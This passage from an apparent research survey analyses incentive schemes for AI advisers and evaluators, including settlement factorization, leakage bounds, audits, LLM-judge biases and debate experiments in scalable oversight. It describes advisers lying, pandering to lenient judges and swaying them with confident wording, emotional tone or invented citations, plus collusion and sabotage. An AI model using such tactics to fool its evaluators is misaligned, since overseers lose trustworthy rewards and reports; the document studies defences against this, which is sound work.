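where the company chooses η, and a smaller value means a harsher penalty. At η = 0.1, the systems switch 0.02 late and 0.02 early, and the company's total loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. It can come as close to zero as the company likes.

The penalty works because the biases are in opposite directions. If both systems wanted to switch 0.2 late, they would agree on that time and incur no penalty. If their biases were 0.2 late and 0.1 early, a harsh penalty would bring both close to the average, 0.05 late. Bergemann and colleagues can correct for unequal biases only if the company knows a rule that links one bias to the other. They leave open how to design the rewards when the company doesn't know such a rule.

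### Benchmarks and what they leave out

One objection to these results is that no company can offer unlimited rewards or know what every possible AI system believes about every other. Bergemann and colleagues largely accept this, though they argue that rewards for AI systems needn't cost money, since increasing a reward in training can just mean increasing a number. They present the peer-scoring theorem as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean. They say that present systems might lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs, and that the theorem might motivate mechanisms that depend less on such details.

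This reading of the theorem is reasonable, but it limits what the theorem can support. The theorem shows that if rewards are free and the systems' beliefs are known and distinct, conflicting aims alone wouldn't stop the company from getting any feasible behavior it wanted. Any difficulty in practice must come from a failure of these assumptions, and the assumption that beliefs are distinct looks especially doubtful. Two systems that have read the same logs could well have the same beliefs about a third reviewer, even if one wants to protect the company and the other wants the migration to go ahead. Peer scoring then can't separate them, however large the rewards. Large rewards also matter only if the system responds to them, which training doesn't guarantee.

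The sandbagging and monitor examples don't depend on what systems believe about each other, and the sandbagging example uses only permissions. Both assume quadratic losses and a bias described by a single number, so their exact figures shouldn't guide a real deployment. Their qualitative lessons, such as the danger of giving better terms to a system that performs badly on a test, seem more likely to carry over.

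All these mechanisms also settle everything in one round, while companies often give an AI system more freedom as it builds up a track record. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to repeated interactions, where the designer can use future permissions to reward or discipline present behavior. Tian separates verification, which limits the claims a system can make, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the system is or does. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it finds isn't always best.

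### Competition without designed rewards

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a listener facing one biased expert learned only a rough range in which the truth lay. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when a user with several biased AI advisers can do as well as with a perfectly aligned one. These advisers care about what the user does, whereas debaters care about being declared the winner.

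The condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' interests matches the user's interests, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. Suppose a company is choosing among three hosting firms, each of which supplies an AI adviser. Each adviser wants what is best for the company, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the company chooses its own firm. No adviser's interests match the company's, but their average equals the company's interests plus 0.1 whichever firm is chosen, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

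In one version of the game, the advisers' makers first commit to how their advisers will converse, and the company then picks the adviser that will serve it best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the company does at most 2ε worse than it would with a perfectly aligned adviser. To see why, suppose ε is zero and the company does worse than it would with the aligned adviser. Any maker could make its adviser behave like the aligned one, and the company would then choose that adviser and gain. Since the average of the makers' interests moves with the company's, at least one maker would also gain by doing this, so the makers' original choices weren't an equilibrium. If the company consults all the advisers instead of picking one, the result needs a further condition, for example that an aligned adviser could teach the company its best action.

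The guarantee weakens if the advisers share a bias. For example, the company might also have the option of keeping its old database, which would earn none of the three firms a bonus. The average bonus would then be 0.1 for migrating and zero for staying, so ε would rise to 0.05 and the company could do up to 0.1 worse. Adding a fourth adviser that gained 0.3 if the company kept the old database would make the average bonuses equal again.

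To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as a stand-in for a person, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. The best weighted combination of the copies matched the original substantially better than the best single copy. Results were similar with real movie ratings and opinion surveys. This is encouraging evidence that errors can cancel out, but rewording one set of instructions naturally produces errors scattered around the original. Real AI companies may share interests, such as selling more AI services, that could push their errors in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that users know how every adviser will behave, which would take extensive testing.

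### Deciding how far to trust an adviser

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, consider a company that has only one adviser and no control over its rewards. They assume that the adviser is aligned with a known probability α, in which case it reports honestly. Otherwise it may report anything, and the company plans for the worst case. They prove that the company's best policy is to accept reports within a trust region and to treat any report outside it as the closest safe belief on the region's boundary, where closeness depends on the company's payoffs.

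For a yes-or-no question, the trust region is a range of probabilities. Suppose the adviser reports the chance that the migration will fail, and its honest estimates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The company chooses a level of preparation between 0 and 1, and loses the squared difference between that level and the outcome, which is 1 if the migration fails and 0 if it succeeds. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give these trust regions:

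| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports the company accepts as stated |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None (it always assumes 50%) |
| 70% | 39% to 61% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even if the adviser is 99% likely to be aligned, the company should treat a report of 99% as if it were 92%. If it responded fully to extreme reports, a misaligned adviser could do more harm by sending them.

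The company doesn't have to commit to this policy. If α is 90%, a report above 76% may come from an aligned adviser with a high estimate or from a misaligned one that privately thinks failure is unlikely. Against the most damaging misaligned adviser, the average chance of failure after such a report is exactly 76%, so the company would choose the same level of preparation without a commitment.

For a yes-or-no question, an adviser that is aligned with probability α below one half is useless in the worst case, because its lies can cancel out its honest reports. With more possible answers, the adviser can be useful at a lower α. Suppose exactly one of ten servers is faulty, each is equally likely to be the one, and the adviser knows which it is. Even if a misaligned adviser names one of the other nine at random, the named server is more likely to be faulty than any other as long as α exceeds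 10%. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold above which the adviser is useful is always between one divided by the number of possible states and one half. They take α as given, but a company that can't observe an AI system's aims will find α hard to estimate.

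## Can an adviser influence the evaluator that rewards it?

On Sunday night the new database is running, but some pages load slowly and a few old invoices are missing. The company asks a language model to evaluate whether the migration succeeded, and gives it the logs, the complaints and the adviser's own account of the weekend, in which the adviser says the missing invoices were duplicates. If the evaluator accepts this without checking, the adviser has influenced the verdict that determines its own reward.

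Advisers can influence the evaluator more easily in some schemes than in others. If a program records whether orders are going through on Monday, the adviser's prose can't change the record. In peer scoring, the label is another adviser's report, which the first adviser can't influence as long as the two can't communicate. But in debate and prover-verifier games between language models, the evaluator reads the advisers' arguments by design, and it may respond to how they are written as well as to what they prove.

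### Separating the decision from the label

The company can't just ignore the report, because it asked for the advice in order to act on it. Della Penna therefore proposes settlement factorization, in which a report may shape the company's decision but not the label that determines the adviser's payment. It has four parts:

1. The company turns each report into an official record of its claims, forecasts and evidence, without the persuasive writing.
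2. It makes its decision using everyone's records.
3. For each adviser, it produces a label from evidence outside that adviser's report, such as hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports.
4. It writes its public explanation from the decision and the supporting evidence, so that the explanation can't introduce a different verdict.

Using separate prompts for the decision and the evaluation isn't enough, because the evaluator could still receive a summary that the adviser wrote, or apply grading criteria that the report can change. Even with factorization, the label may depend on the decision, since the company sees only the outcome of the plan it follows. The scoring rule has to handle that dependence.

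### What leakage costs

The condition for honesty has four quantities:

- The score margin, m, is the least by which a truthful report's expected score exceeds a false one's, when the company uses a reference label that the adviser can't influence. The reference might be the verdict of an engineer who never sees the report.
- The outside interest, D, is the most that the adviser could gain from the decision itself by misreporting.
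- The label sensitivity, L, is the most that a change of label can alter the payment. If payments range from 0 to 1, L is at most 1.
- The leakage, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual label and the reference label give to any result, for any report and situation. If the engineer would declare success 50% of the time and the language model does so 60% of the time, ε is at least 0.1.

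Suppose that under the reference label, a truthful report has an expected score of T and a false one F. Switching to the actual label can lower the first by at most Lε and raise the second by at most Lε. The truthful report's remaining advantage is therefore at least

(T − Lε) − (F + Lε) = (T − F) − 2Lε ≥ m − 2Lε.

The adviser may also gain up to D from the decision by lying, so honesty is certain to be its best policy if

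m > D + 2Lε.

With m = 0.2, D = 0.04 and L = 1, leakage must stay below 0.08. The language model's chance of declaring success would have to differ from the engineer's by less than eight percentage points, whatever the adviser wrote.

The factor of 2 is there because the adviser can profit from a bad evaluator in two ways. Suppose the adviser thinks success and failure are equally likely. It earns a point if it forecasts more than 50% and the label is "success", or if it forecasts 50% or less and the label is "failure". Under the engineer's label, it expects 0.5 points from either forecast. Now suppose ε is 0.1.

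In one case, the evaluator is fair unless an optimistic report sways it. An honest adviser still has an expected reward of 0.5, but an optimistic report raises the chance of a "success" label to 60% and the expected reward to 0.6. The adviser therefore gains 0.1, or Lε, by influencing the label.

In the other case, the evaluator declares success 60% of the time whatever anyone writes. An honest adviser expects a reward of 0.4 and an optimistic one 0.6, so lying gains 0.2, or 2Lε. The optimistic adviser is pandering to an evaluator that was already lenient, without influencing the label. If a company measured only how much the label changes from one report to another, it would halve the possible loss but miss an evaluator that was equally lenient to everyone.

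The loss is often smaller than 2Lε. Under the Brier score, an adviser that raises both its forecast and the chance of a "success" label from 50% to 60% gains 0.01. But with reports in steps of ten percentage points, the Brier score's margin is also 0.01, so the guarantee requires leakage below 0.005. Suppose an adviser believes the chance of success is 90%. Reporting 90% gives it an expected score of −0.09. If claiming 100% raises the chance of a "success" label to 92%, overclaiming raises its expected score to −0.08. The logarithmic score has no finite L, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless the company caps the payments.

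### Raising the stakes, auditing and adding noise

If the company multiplies its payments by c, both m and L grow by the same factor while D stays the same. The condition becomes

c(m − 2Lε) > D.

In the example, if ε is 0.09, the company can restore honesty by more than doubling the payments. If ε is 0.1 or more, the expression in brackets is zero or negative, and the condition fails however much the company pays, because raising the payments increases the reward for swaying the evaluator at least as fast as the reward for honesty. Raising the payments also doesn't help if D grows with them, as it might for a vendor whose future contracts depend on the size of the company's budget.

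The company can instead audit some cases at random, paying by the engineer's label with probability p and by the language model's otherwise. This reduces the leakage to (1 − p)ε, so honesty is guaranteed if

p > 1 − (m − D)/(2Lε).

At ε = 0.2, the company must audit more than 60% of cases. If the language model's verdict costs $1 and the engineer's costs $101, that comes to about $61 per case. Auditing fewer cases guarantees nothing by itself, but the company can combine audits with larger payments. If it audits 55% of cases, the leakage falls to 0.09, and slightly more than doubling the payments is then enough for the guarantee.

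The chance of an audit must not depend on the adviser's report, or the adviser could lie in ways that made an audit less likely. Della Penna also warns against penalizing an adviser whenever the two labels disagree. Both labels contain random errors, so the company would need repeated comparisons to distinguish manipulation from chance.

Before choosing an audit rate, the company has to know ε. Testing can show that an evaluator leaks, but it can't rule out that an untried report would sway the evaluator more. Della Penna therefore borrows differential privacy, a standard from data protection, which limits the evaluator's response by construction. If no change to the report can multiply the probability of any label by more than e^δ, the leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ). To keep the leakage below 0.08, no label's probability may rise by more than about 8.7% of its previous value.

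Engineers usually meet this standard by adding random noise, which makes the label harder to manipulate but also less informative. If payment depends only on whether the report matches a yes-or-no label, replacing some labels with coin tosses shrinks m and ε in the same proportion. This is equivalent to lowering the stakes, so it doesn't help. Keeping the report from the evaluator avoids this loss of information. Della Penna leaves open how large the loss from noise is in general.

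A label built from several tests can also depend on the adviser's report even when no single test result does. Suppose two tests each pass half the time whatever the adviser reports, but they always agree if it was honest and always disagree if it lied. A label based on whether they agree would then depend entirely on the report, even though checking either test alone would reveal no influence.

### The ghost reference

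So far the company has had an engineer whose verdict could serve as a reference. Della Penna shows how to build a reference from any evaluator. The company runs the same evaluator but replaces the adviser's report with a "ghost", a report drawn at random from a distribution fixed in advance. The adviser can then affect the resulting label only through the decision.

Suppose that, all else equal, the language model declares success 50% of the time after the plainest report and 70% of the time after the most polished one. The best reference is 60%, which is within 0.1 of both rates. A ghost drawn from the two reports with equal probability achieves this. A ghost that is always the plainest report gives a reference of 50% and a leakage of 0.2. No ghost can have a higher leakage than that, so the leakage of any ghost is at most twice the achievable minimum of 0.1.

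Della Penna compares this to the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only truthful mechanisms. Here, a designer can consider only factorized schemes, because any payment scheme can be described as a factorized one with some amount of leakage. In both cases, redescribing a scheme does not improve it.

The ghost also has the evaluator's other faults. If the language model declares success 60% of the time regardless of what anyone reports, so does the ghost, and the measured leakage is zero. The leniency is now part of the reference label and lowers m instead, so pandering is as profitable as before. A company that wants correct labels still needs an independent way to determine them.

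### Leaving out the adviser's own report

A leave-one-out label has no leakage by definition, because it uses only other advisers' reports. To compare it with payment based on a shared result, suppose the migration works only if the plan was written for the software version that the servers run. There are two possible versions, each equally likely for the plan and for the servers. Eleven advisers check the plan and eleven others check the servers. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The company takes a majority vote within each group and compares the two results to conclude whether the versions match.

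If the company pays everyone according to this conclusion and the true answer, an adviser's report matters only when the other ten advisers on the same question split five to five. This happens about 10% of the time, so an honest adviser expects at most about 0.10L more than a lying one. With 51 advisers on each question, the limit falls to about 0.0014L.

Under the leave-one-out scheme, each adviser earns a point for matching the majority of the other ten who checked the same question, and a coin toss settles ties. An honest adviser matches about 66% of the time and a lying one about 34%, so honesty earns about 0.32 more points per question on average. With 51 advisers on each question, this margin rises to about 0.40.

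This is mainly a case against group pay, though Della Penna presents it as a case for factorization. The limit of 0.10L applies only to payments that ignore what the individual adviser reported. If the company paid each adviser for matching a majority that included its own vote, the margin would still be 0.32. When the others are tied, the adviser's vote decides the majority, so it matches the majority whether it is honest or lying. Leaving out the adviser's own report matters more when the evaluator is a language model, because a single persuasive report could determine the verdict.

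### What factorization leaves unsolved

Leave-one-out labels still have the problems of peer scoring, including shared mistakes and collusion. They also fail if one company enters the same adviser under several names, because excluding one copy's report leaves the other copies to vote for it. A factorized scheme can also faithfully apply a bad standard, such as one that rewards speed and ignores security.

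The theory is also incomplete. The ghost reference applies to one description of how a scheme produces its labels and payments, and the same scheme may have other descriptions with less leakage. Finding the best one is an open problem. A scheme can also be safe despite high leakage if its payments ignore the part of the label that the adviser can change. Della Penna conjectures that any sufficiently robust advice scheme, including its written explanations, has a nearly equivalent factorized version. The work contains no experiments, though it proposes some, such as gradually revealing an adviser's report to the evaluator and tracking how the reward for honesty changes.

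### How easily language-model judges are swayed

Studies of bias in language-model judges give a rough idea of how large ε might be. If rewording an answer without changing its content alters the verdict in 10 of 100 cases, the average leakage is about 0.1 relative to the verdict on the original wording. The theorem uses the worst-case leakage, which can be much higher. An adviser that knew which verdicts its wording would change would face a leakage of 1 in those cases.

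An adviser's most obvious tactic is to sound confident, because this takes no effort and can be done whether the report is true or false. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that more assertive wording shifted the probability of the verdict by about 0.04 to 0.11 with ordinary judging prompts. The shift was 0.08 to 0.14 under one prompt that asked for reasoning, so asking a judge to reason doesn't necessarily reduce the effect. A protocol designed to resist such cues reduced the shift to at most 0.02.

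Judges may also prefer their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a high score for one's own work doesn't prove bias, because the work may be better, so researchers need an independent comparison. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. If each ranking contained eight answers, moving up 1.22 positions means passing about 17% of the seven rival answers, which implies a leakage of about 0.17.

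The size of a judge's preference for its own answers varies widely. *UDA* (2025) measured values from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, with some judges underrating their own answers. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall preference when GPT-5.4 judged whether models had used software tools correctly. Compared with a program's verdict, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012, which was within the range for other models' work.

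*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. More capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more biased. Having judges compare the answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would lower a leakage of 0.17 to about 0.12, still above the limit of 0.08 in the example.

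Findings on length are less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on a standard set of questions, but cautioned against generalizing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models clearly favored padded answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. An adviser would need to know which judge it faced to exploit these preferences.

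In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared several kinds of bias in the same judges. They gave five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They then altered one feature and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question. The table converts their results, and two of the results above, into an implied leakage. The last column gives the audit rate needed if m = 0.2, D = 0.04 and L = 1.

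| Feature | Source | Implied leakage | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording, ordinary prompt | *Faithful or Fabricated?* | 0.04–0.11 | 0–27% |
| Judge's own answer | *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | about 0.17 | about 53% |
| Emotional tone on either answer | Lukassen and colleagues | 0.29–0.38 | 72–79% |
| Invented citation on the better answer | Lukassen and colleagues | 0.26–0.35 | 69–77% |
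| Padding on the better answer | Lukassen and colleagues | 0.10–0.19 | 20–58% |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | Lukassen and colleagues | 0.01–0.06 | None |
| Order of the answers | Lukassen and colleagues | 0.01–0.06 | None |

The largest figures probably overstate what a dishonest adviser could gain. The 2026 judges marked padded answers down, so an adviser couldn't gain by padding its own. An honest adviser could still lose to a liar by writing more, but it could avoid this by being brief. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that marking down an invented citation may be good judgment, and that the emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear. A judge's preference for its own answers differs from the other biases because an adviser that is the same model as the judge may receive a bonus whether or not it tells the truth. The bonus is unfair to rivals, but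 it makes lying more rewarding only if it is larger for false reports.

Confident wording therefore gives the best estimate of the leakage an adviser could exploit. That estimate ranges from 0.04 to 0.11, and the limit is 0.08, so with those margins some ordinary judges would be safe without audits and others wouldn't.

Counting changed verdicts can also miss some leakage. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. For four of the features, including emotional tone and answer order, a typical model changed its probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a company used that probability as a reward, an adviser could benefit from the shift even with the same verdict.

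Some of these biases are easy to remove. Lukassen and colleagues note that asking a decision model about both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect of order, though it doubles the number of queries. But the company can only correct for features it knows about, and an adviser trained against a fixed judge can discover others, as critics in some debate experiments have done.

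## Does hearing a critic make a weak judge more accurate?

An evaluator can be a poor judge of arguments even if no adviser has learned to exploit it. If the manager finds a false account of a log line as convincing as a true one, a debate about the migration rewards lying as much as honesty. The proofs for debate assume the judge can settle the last disputed claim. Researchers have tested whether truth has an advantage before an actual judge, using advisers not trained in the game.

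Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser and no opponent. In the standard version, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and makes it the wrong one half the time. The judge's accuracy then translates into an incentive. Suppose an adviser earns a point whenever the judge accepts its answer, and the judge is right with probability a. On average, defending the true answer earns more than defending the false one by

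a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

The formula holds for both debate and consultancy. A judge who is right half the time gives advisers no reason to prefer the truth, and one who is right 80% of the time gives them a truthful-advice margin of 0.6. But this margin is an average over questions. If the judge is always wrong on the same fifth of questions, an adviser who can recognize those questions does best by lying on all of them.

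### Hidden evidence

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people judge one- or two-turn debates about hard reading-comprehension questions without access to the full text. The debates did not make the judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates and skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, for margins of 0.68 and 0.48. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the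 debaters, the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy disappeared.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge, but found that debate between language models beat consultancy. According to Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

Hiding the text favors debate because the judge lacks evidence that would be easy to understand, and each debater has a reason to quote whatever helps its side. This resembles the situation of Milgrom and Roberts's competing vendors, who can withhold documents but can't forge them. A manager who can already see the logs but can't interpret them needs a different kind of help.

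In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks that included mathematics, programming, logic and image understanding, with weaker language models as judges. When judges could see the whole problem, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

### Human judges and assigned positions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and one assigned side in the consultancies, citing reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate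 than after consultancy. The difference among skeptics was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The assigned positions explain part of this advantage. By Rahman and colleagues' session counts, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% when it defended the false one. If those rates held, judges would be about as accurate with a consultant that was right 70% of the time as with debate. A company with a usually reliable adviser might therefore gain little accuracy from adding an opponent.

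The assigned positions are useful for studying incentives, though, because the margin depends on how often the judge accepts true and false answers, not on how often the adviser gives each. The judges accepted the consultant's true answers 84% of the time and its false ones 63%, a margin of 0.21, compared with 0.40 in the debates. But a model told to defend a false answer may argue less skillfully than one that has chosen to lie.

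Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that their adviser was usually right. In their first study, 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model. Both groups would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers, and the arguments gave no statistically significant overall benefit.

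In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help participants when the model was wrong, which is when an evaluator is most needed. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, so hearing both sides may also have led some of them to doubt good answers.

Carro and colleagues studied 507 people judging claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

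The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from a coin toss. At the group's final accuracy of 57.6%, the margin is only 0.15. Two other groups that read debates before discussing them improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Weighting several judges' votes by their confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion among the judges added no improvement.

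The debates had less consistent effects on weaker language models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief in its instructions, debate lowered its accuracy further, from 13% to 8%. Rahman and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Their AI judges, which imitated particular people, reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Debate's success with human judges therefore doesn't guarantee success with the models that would replace them in automated training, or vice versa.

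### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the hidden evidence and the assigned positions. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. A critic running on the same model then decided whether it agreed with the answer. Both argued their case over two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

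The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that always agrees with the proposer scores poorly on this measure. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, that judge is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 out of 100.

The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, and the logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The last column of the table shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem for itself.

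| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain | Judge did its own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
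| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected barely changed. A company that trains on the verdicts should care most about wrongly endorsed answers, because training on them rewards mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. On the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and the judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. The judge must also treat the criticism as a claim to check. A manager who notes that the advisers disagree about a log line, but doesn't open last month's backup log, learns very little.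 On the unsuccessful pairs, judges did less checking themselves after receiving the criticism.

Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the models in the pairs where debate failed. Debate therefore needs more than checking being easier than solving.

The researchers tested the first condition directly by giving the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge of the same size. This judge scored 80.5 after consultancy, up from the smaller judge's 69.2, but its score after debate was almost unchanged at 83.7, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The evidence for the second condition is only a correlation, and both conditions failed on the same two pairs, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone.

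*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) suggests why simply telling a judge to check may not work. When judges had to commit to their own solution before scoring a program, those able to solve the problem accepted fewer bad programs. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge that couldn't solve the problem did worse.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. Elasky and colleagues had told judges to distrust the proposer's defense of its own answer. With simpler instructions, the smaller Qwen judge did better after consultancy, and debate's gain fell to 7.3 points. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable figure for this pair.

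Extra text doesn't explain the gain, because adding a second consultant with its own solution gave no reliable improvement. The exchange of arguments didn't matter much either. On the successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening did as well as those who read the whole debate, and reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let participants choose their own positions, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges in that study tended to endorse a plausible argument even when both participants were wrong.

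### Learning from a critic or deferring to it

The researchers later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 68.2 after consultancy and 74.6 after debate, but 75.0 when it saw only the proposed answer, so debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's speeches made the model less accurate.

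A reader of that update objected that macro-F1 could favor debate by rewarding balanced verdicts, and that the setup was closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate. On macro-F1, Elasky and colleagues showed that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three original successes. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, rose by 13 to 14 points. By the earlier formula, the proposer's margin for a correct answer grew by 0.26 to 0.29. This margin rewards being right, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty, since a proposer with a wrong answer has usually made a mistake rather than lied.

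The researchers accepted the second point, which limits what the experiment can show about the critic. On the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A company that trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and saved the cost of a judge. The judge is worth having only if it can resist a critic that is mistaken or dishonest. Yet the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The cases that misled the critic were probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that much of the time the judge accepts the critic's verdict without checking it.

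Nobody rewarded the critic for changing the judge's mind, so it had no reason to invent a flaw. The experiment is good evidence that one honest critique can convey a strong model's knowledge to a weak judge. It does not show whether the critic would still be honest if its reward depended on the verdict.

The benefit may also depend on the task. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge in spotting sabotage in AI safety research.

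### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Researchers can optimize arguments without training a model by generating many and keeping the most persuasive. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) did this for 28 questions. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

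Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. If the pool has N candidates, the one ranked k-th from the bottom is the winner with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the solution the judge rates highest is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% in a random draw. The researchers could do the same for the critic by favoring the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate most. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs measured whether the selected solutions were correct, not whether the judge's verdicts were.

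On programming problems, selecting the judge's favorite solutions lowered the share that were correct, but adding a critique reversed the effect. On logic puzzles, selection raised that share by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean. Rebuttals may therefore matter more under selection pressure than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

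Selecting harsher critiques made no detectable difference overall. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimates over many critiques helped considerably, but favoring the most damaging critiques had little effect in most settings. The weak effect of harsher critiques is mildly surprising because the theory of debate relies on the opponent trying to win. But the sample was small, and the researchers suggest that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

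In one of their examples, a judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a center with two neighbors, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and then four more on average to reach the other, so the true answer is 5, and both the formula and the stronger critique's calculation were wrong.

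### When advisers improve and the judge does not

The company's advisers will probably improve faster than its manager, and Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes suggests that this could favor debate. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better. Khan and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since stronger debaters made judges more accurate and stronger consultants made them less accurate. As Recchia and colleagues note, the judges' accuracy fell because they agreed more often with stronger consultants.

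In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used four games, including debate, and expressed ability as an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given rating gap, but success in every game declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

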